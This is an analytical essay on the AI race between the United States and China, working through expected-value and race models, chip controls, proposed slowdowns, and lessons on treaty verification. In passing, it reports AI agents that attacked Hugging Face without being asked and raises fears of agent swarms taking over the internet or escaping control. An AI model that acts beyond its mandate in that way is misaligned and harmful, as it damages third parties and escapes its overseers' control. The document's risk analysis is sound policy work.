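Let q be the chance that a democracy builds transformative AI first, and r the chance that the builder, whoever it is, loses control of it. Count loss of control as worth 0, a democratic outcome with the AI under control as worth 1, and an authoritarian outcome with the AI under control as worth a. The expected value is then

(1 − r)(q + (1 − q)a).

The first bracket is the chance that the builder keeps control. The second is the average value of the outcome if it does. Racing helps by raising q but hurts by raising r.

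Suppose racing raises q from 0.6 to 0.8 and r from 0.10 to 0.20. The last column shows how high r could go before racing stopped being worthwhile.

| Value of a | Racing | Not racing | Highest acceptable r when racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.325 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.768 | 0.828 | about 0.14 |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. In this example, racing is worthwhile only if a is below 0.5. Two people can therefore agree that democracy is better (both put a below 1) and agree on every probability, but still disagree about racing.

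In the earlier example about moral progress under one-party rule, *a* can fall on either side of that line. If the best possible future is worth 200 times as much as an ordinary good one, *a* is about 0.14 and racing is clearly better, but if it is worth only twice as much as an ordinary good one, *a* is about 0.92 and racing is worse.

The formula gives both builders the same r, which may be wrong. When a is 0.5, racing and not racing tie. Adding ten points to the authoritarian builder's risk puts racing ahead, but only by 0.71 to 0.70. If that builder's risk is instead ten points lower, as it might be if MattJ is right about fearful autocrats, racing falls behind by 0.73 to 0.74.

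Giving a democratic outcome the full value of 1 assumes that the country stays democratic. Someone who values the authoritarian outcome, a, at 0.45 narrowly favours racing on that assumption. But if there is a one in four chance that a president or chief executive uses the AI to seize power, and the result is no better than the authoritarian outcome, a democratic win is worth only about 0.86, and racing becomes narrowly the worse choice. Anyone who wants to race for democracy therefore has a strong reason to fix the weaknesses in democratic control of AI first.

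### How rivalry makes builders careless

The risk of losing control depends on how careful builders choose to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of that choice in *Racing to the Precipice*.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by reducing safety.

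A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's enmity toward its rival. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams go on cutting until the gain equals the cost, at

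s = µ/(en),

or they choose full safety if this comes to more than 1.

The paper also works out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With µ at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
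| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely here. But when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large, adding teams makes disaster less likely, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that learns a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. This complicates the case for more openness between the United States and China.

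Enmity (e) in this model expresses the same judgement as a in the formula, but on a reversed scale. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, so a democracy that thinks an authoritarian win would be worthless has an e of 1. That belief strengthens the case for racing in the formula, but it also makes the race more dangerous in the model. American officials who persuade themselves that losing to China would leave nothing of value may be right, but they will also accept more risk from their own developers.

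In the model, every team feels the same enmity, no law limits what a team can do, and nobody learns from small accidents. Its percentages are therefore not estimates of the real danger. Its account of why builders become careless is more useful, and it fits the way American developers dropped their promises to pause.

### A lead for a coalition of democracies

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wanted the United States and its allies to have a large enough lead to spend part of it on safety. He thought a two-month lead over China would leave America no room to slow down at a dangerous moment, while a two-year lead would leave plenty.

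Amodei adds a military reason. He thinks a country facing a rival three years ahead in AI could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen against Second World War marines. The democracies in his proposed coalition would deny adversaries chips and chipmaking machines, and would use AI to defend one another. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, while countries outside the coalition would face growing disadvantages for staying out.

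Chips are the main lever because China is short of them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones. The estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to curb this renting by requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except for companies based in the United States. Beijing threatened to retaliate. The same week, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones existed, so the policy could loosen before it has had much effect.

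The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that the coalition strategy is self-defeating. To dominate China, the coalition would have to quickly build AI far more capable than people. China would see this and hurry too. Nobody knows how to control such AI, and the race would leave no time to find out. Whichever side finished first would lose control of what it had built.

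Tegmark's argument is a claim about r. If racing pushed r to 0.9, its best possible result would be worth only 0.1, however high q was, while not racing is worth at least 0.54 in the example. His argument is much weaker if control turns out to be fairly easy. It also depends on China slowing down if America did, and China has its own reasons to want advanced AI.

Tegmark's alternative is for each government to set safety standards for its own AI companies, as governments do for drugs, and to let them build any tool that meets those standards. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants to lose control of an AI built on its own soil, so each has a selfish reason to do this even if it doesn't trust the other. But a government that thinks it is behind may decide that strict standards would slow it down too much.

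Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts more of Amodei's case and agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", because factories, energy, minerals and alliances also decide wars, and a slightly better model doesn't replace them. He also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant. AI could be decisive in a narrower way, for instance by disabling an enemy's communications, and still be controllable. But AI powerful enough to justify the most desperate race would also be the hardest to control.

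Chip controls could also make China more hostile. When every team in the race model knows the others' capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the level of enmity. Suppose chip controls raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3, but the resentment they cause raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.75. The leader is then more likely to win, but its safety level is still 0.4.

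### Have leaders spent a lead on safety?

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, calls for the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to gain time for managing risks. A lead lets a country slow down, but the country may prefer to stay further ahead.

The history of nuclear weapons isn't encouraging, because the United States twice kept building them after learning that its rival was behind. Fear of a German bomb was the main reason for hurrying the Manhattan Project. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had established that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the project continued at full speed. America was still fighting Japan, which gave it another reason to continue. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project on grounds of conscience. In 1961, satellite photographs showed that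 the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than Americans had feared, and fewer than the United States, but the United States still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

AI developers have done a little better. In 2026, when American developers were more than six months ahead of Chinese ones, OpenAI twice paused important training, but only for weeks. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He is describing his own company, though, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause that same year.

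One reason leading developers don't use their lead over China to take more time on safety is that they worry more about each other. OpenAI and Anthropic are each other's nearest rivals. In the race model, a leader's caution depends on the distance to the second team, wherever that team is, and keeping chips out of China doesn't widen the gap between these two companies. To turn a national lead into time for safety, the American developers would have to slow down together.

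### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei proposed something like this in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

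He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Today's models can teach them a lot, so he thinks even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. His plan doesn't stop training. It has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
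2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and check whether they comply.

The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said they agreed with the need for a slower pace. Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But a poll from early October, which josefely (2026) quotes in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. Voters don't choose a president on this question alone, so an elected government can race in the name of democracy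 while most of its citizens would like it to slow down.

Amodei still insists on staying ahead of China. He wants any slowdown to come with tighter limits on chips, better protection against model theft, and measures against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). In his November essay, he called a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He proposed legislation with a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over all the work of improving itself.

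Anthropic's own success may have made a slowdown harder. Amodei argues that a careful company near the front pulls the others towards better safety, which he calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that such a company also pulls the others into racing towards superintelligence. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

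### What a slowdown would cost

Whether Amodei can have both a slower pace and a lead depends on how quickly China would catch up. ChinaTalk argues that if America slowed down by six months, China would gain less than the six months commonly assumed, because Chinese progress depends partly on American progress.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, judging by release dates. The true gap may be closer to nine, since American developers often keep their best models private for a while. The Institute for Progress estimates that America's advantage in computing power should by itself give a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers recover half of that through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. They also save money by waiting, because the training data used for the most advanced models gets much cheaper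 within months. If American developers held back each new model for six months, Chinese developers would have nothing newer to copy during that time.

Cutting back on computing power would shorten the United States' lead, but perhaps not by much. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so if it provides a 13-month lead, each doubling accounts for a little over three months. Halving American developers' computing power would therefore shorten that lead by about three months.

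These estimates are rough, and conditions are changing. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers can collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, Chinese developers will fall further behind, but they will also depend less on American releases, so delaying those releases will hold them back less. The estimates also come from a period when people did most of the research. If AI takes over that work, the first developer to automate it could quickly extend its lead, and a lead of a few months would matter far more.

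If ChinaTalk is roughly right, the original example overstates what racing achieves. With racing, q is 0.8 and r is 0.20. If a slowdown halved r to 0.10 and reduced q only to 0.75, it would score 0.675 against 0.64 for racing, even for someone who thinks an authoritarian outcome is worth nothing. For that person, racing would be better only if the slowdown reduced q below about 0.71. People who fear a Chinese victory and people who fear losing control could therefore support the same policy, as long as the slowdown was modest and the lead fairly secure.

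### Talks between Washington and Beijing

If the United States and China both slowed down, neither would lose its position. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, as Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

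Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which leaves each government to decide what counts as major. China's official news agency reported a more general remark by Xi, that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The agreement Bessent described goes somewhat further than a 2024 statement by Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

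On the same day, Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as The Daily Jagran reports in *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The two governments have announced no inspections and no limits on what either may train. A warning channel is still worth having, because a government that sees an escaped AI agent attacking its networks might otherwise think the attack was deliberate. The two governments expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

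China has reasons to distrust American proposals for restraint. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Party newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep an American monopoly. A slowdown that froze both countries' positions would leave China permanently second. Amodei wants to keep the chip controls during negotiations, which protects the American lead if the talks fail. But if the controls aren't open to negotiation, China gets little in return for agreeing. The United States could instead offer to sell some chips to datacentres that inspectors can monitor.

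Language may also matter. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci cites research which found that describing an adversary in negative terms makes the public less willing to cooperate with it, even against a shared threat. He suggests talking about what both countries stand to lose, as the superpowers did in Cold War arms talks.

### Whose promise could the other side check?

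Any agreement to slow down would be worthless if one country could secretly ignore it. The standard cautionary example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 and bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then expanded its programme, mostly in laboratories disguised as civilian ones, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. The West had little proof of the programme's size until a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Moscow admitted the breach only in 1992.

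The United States had a much smaller scandal of the same sort. President Nixon ordered the destruction of the country's biological and toxin weapons in 1969 and 1970, but the CIA kept a small stock of poisons, which a Senate committee exposed in 1975. To run a secret programme of Soviet size, an American government would have had to hide it from Congress and the press, even though thousands of employees could talk without fearing for their lives. The Manhattan Project shows that such secrecy was possible during a world war, but it would have been much harder to maintain through twenty years of peace.

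Inspections can partly substitute for a free press. In 1987, while it was still breaking the biological weapons treaty, the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which let each side inspect the other's missile sites. It destroyed 1,846 missiles, and the United States destroyed 846. The inspections ended in 2001, and Washington later accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned. Missiles are easier to count than germs, and Soviet policy was changing quickly in the late 1980s. Even so, the same authoritarian government complied with a treaty that allowed inspections while breaking one that did not.

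Outsiders can check a democracy's promises more easily, but democracies don't always keep them for long. In 2018 the United States openly left the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme because a new president disagreed with the last one, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. China would have to worry that a successor to Trump might abandon an AI agreement, and the United States that China might secretly break it. Secret cheating is the greater danger in a race that could be over in months, because the other side gets no warning, whereas a public withdrawal at least lets it start racing again.

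AI hardware can be found and counted, like missiles, but its use is hard to verify, like that of germs in a laboratory. Large datacentres use so much electricity that satellites and power records can reveal them, and inspectors could count the chips inside. But a building full of chips looks the same whether it is running a translation service or training a superintelligence. Researchers have suggested that developers keep sealed logs of how they use their chips, so that inspectors can rerun random samples of the work and compare the results. Fist and colleagues want governments to fund the development of such methods now, so that they are ready if the two countries decide to use them.

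Each country would learn from inspections how close the other was, which in the race model makes builders less careful. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, and that rivals who trust each other could agree to be more careful than they otherwise would be in a race. Knowing each other's progress is dangerous mainly when no agreement limits what each side does with that knowledge.

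The American lead could make an agreement easier for the United States to accept. If China would need seven months of secret work to catch up, and inspectors could detect such work within three, the United States could sign without relying on China's honesty for its security. With a lead of two months, it would need inspectors who could find a hidden project almost at once.
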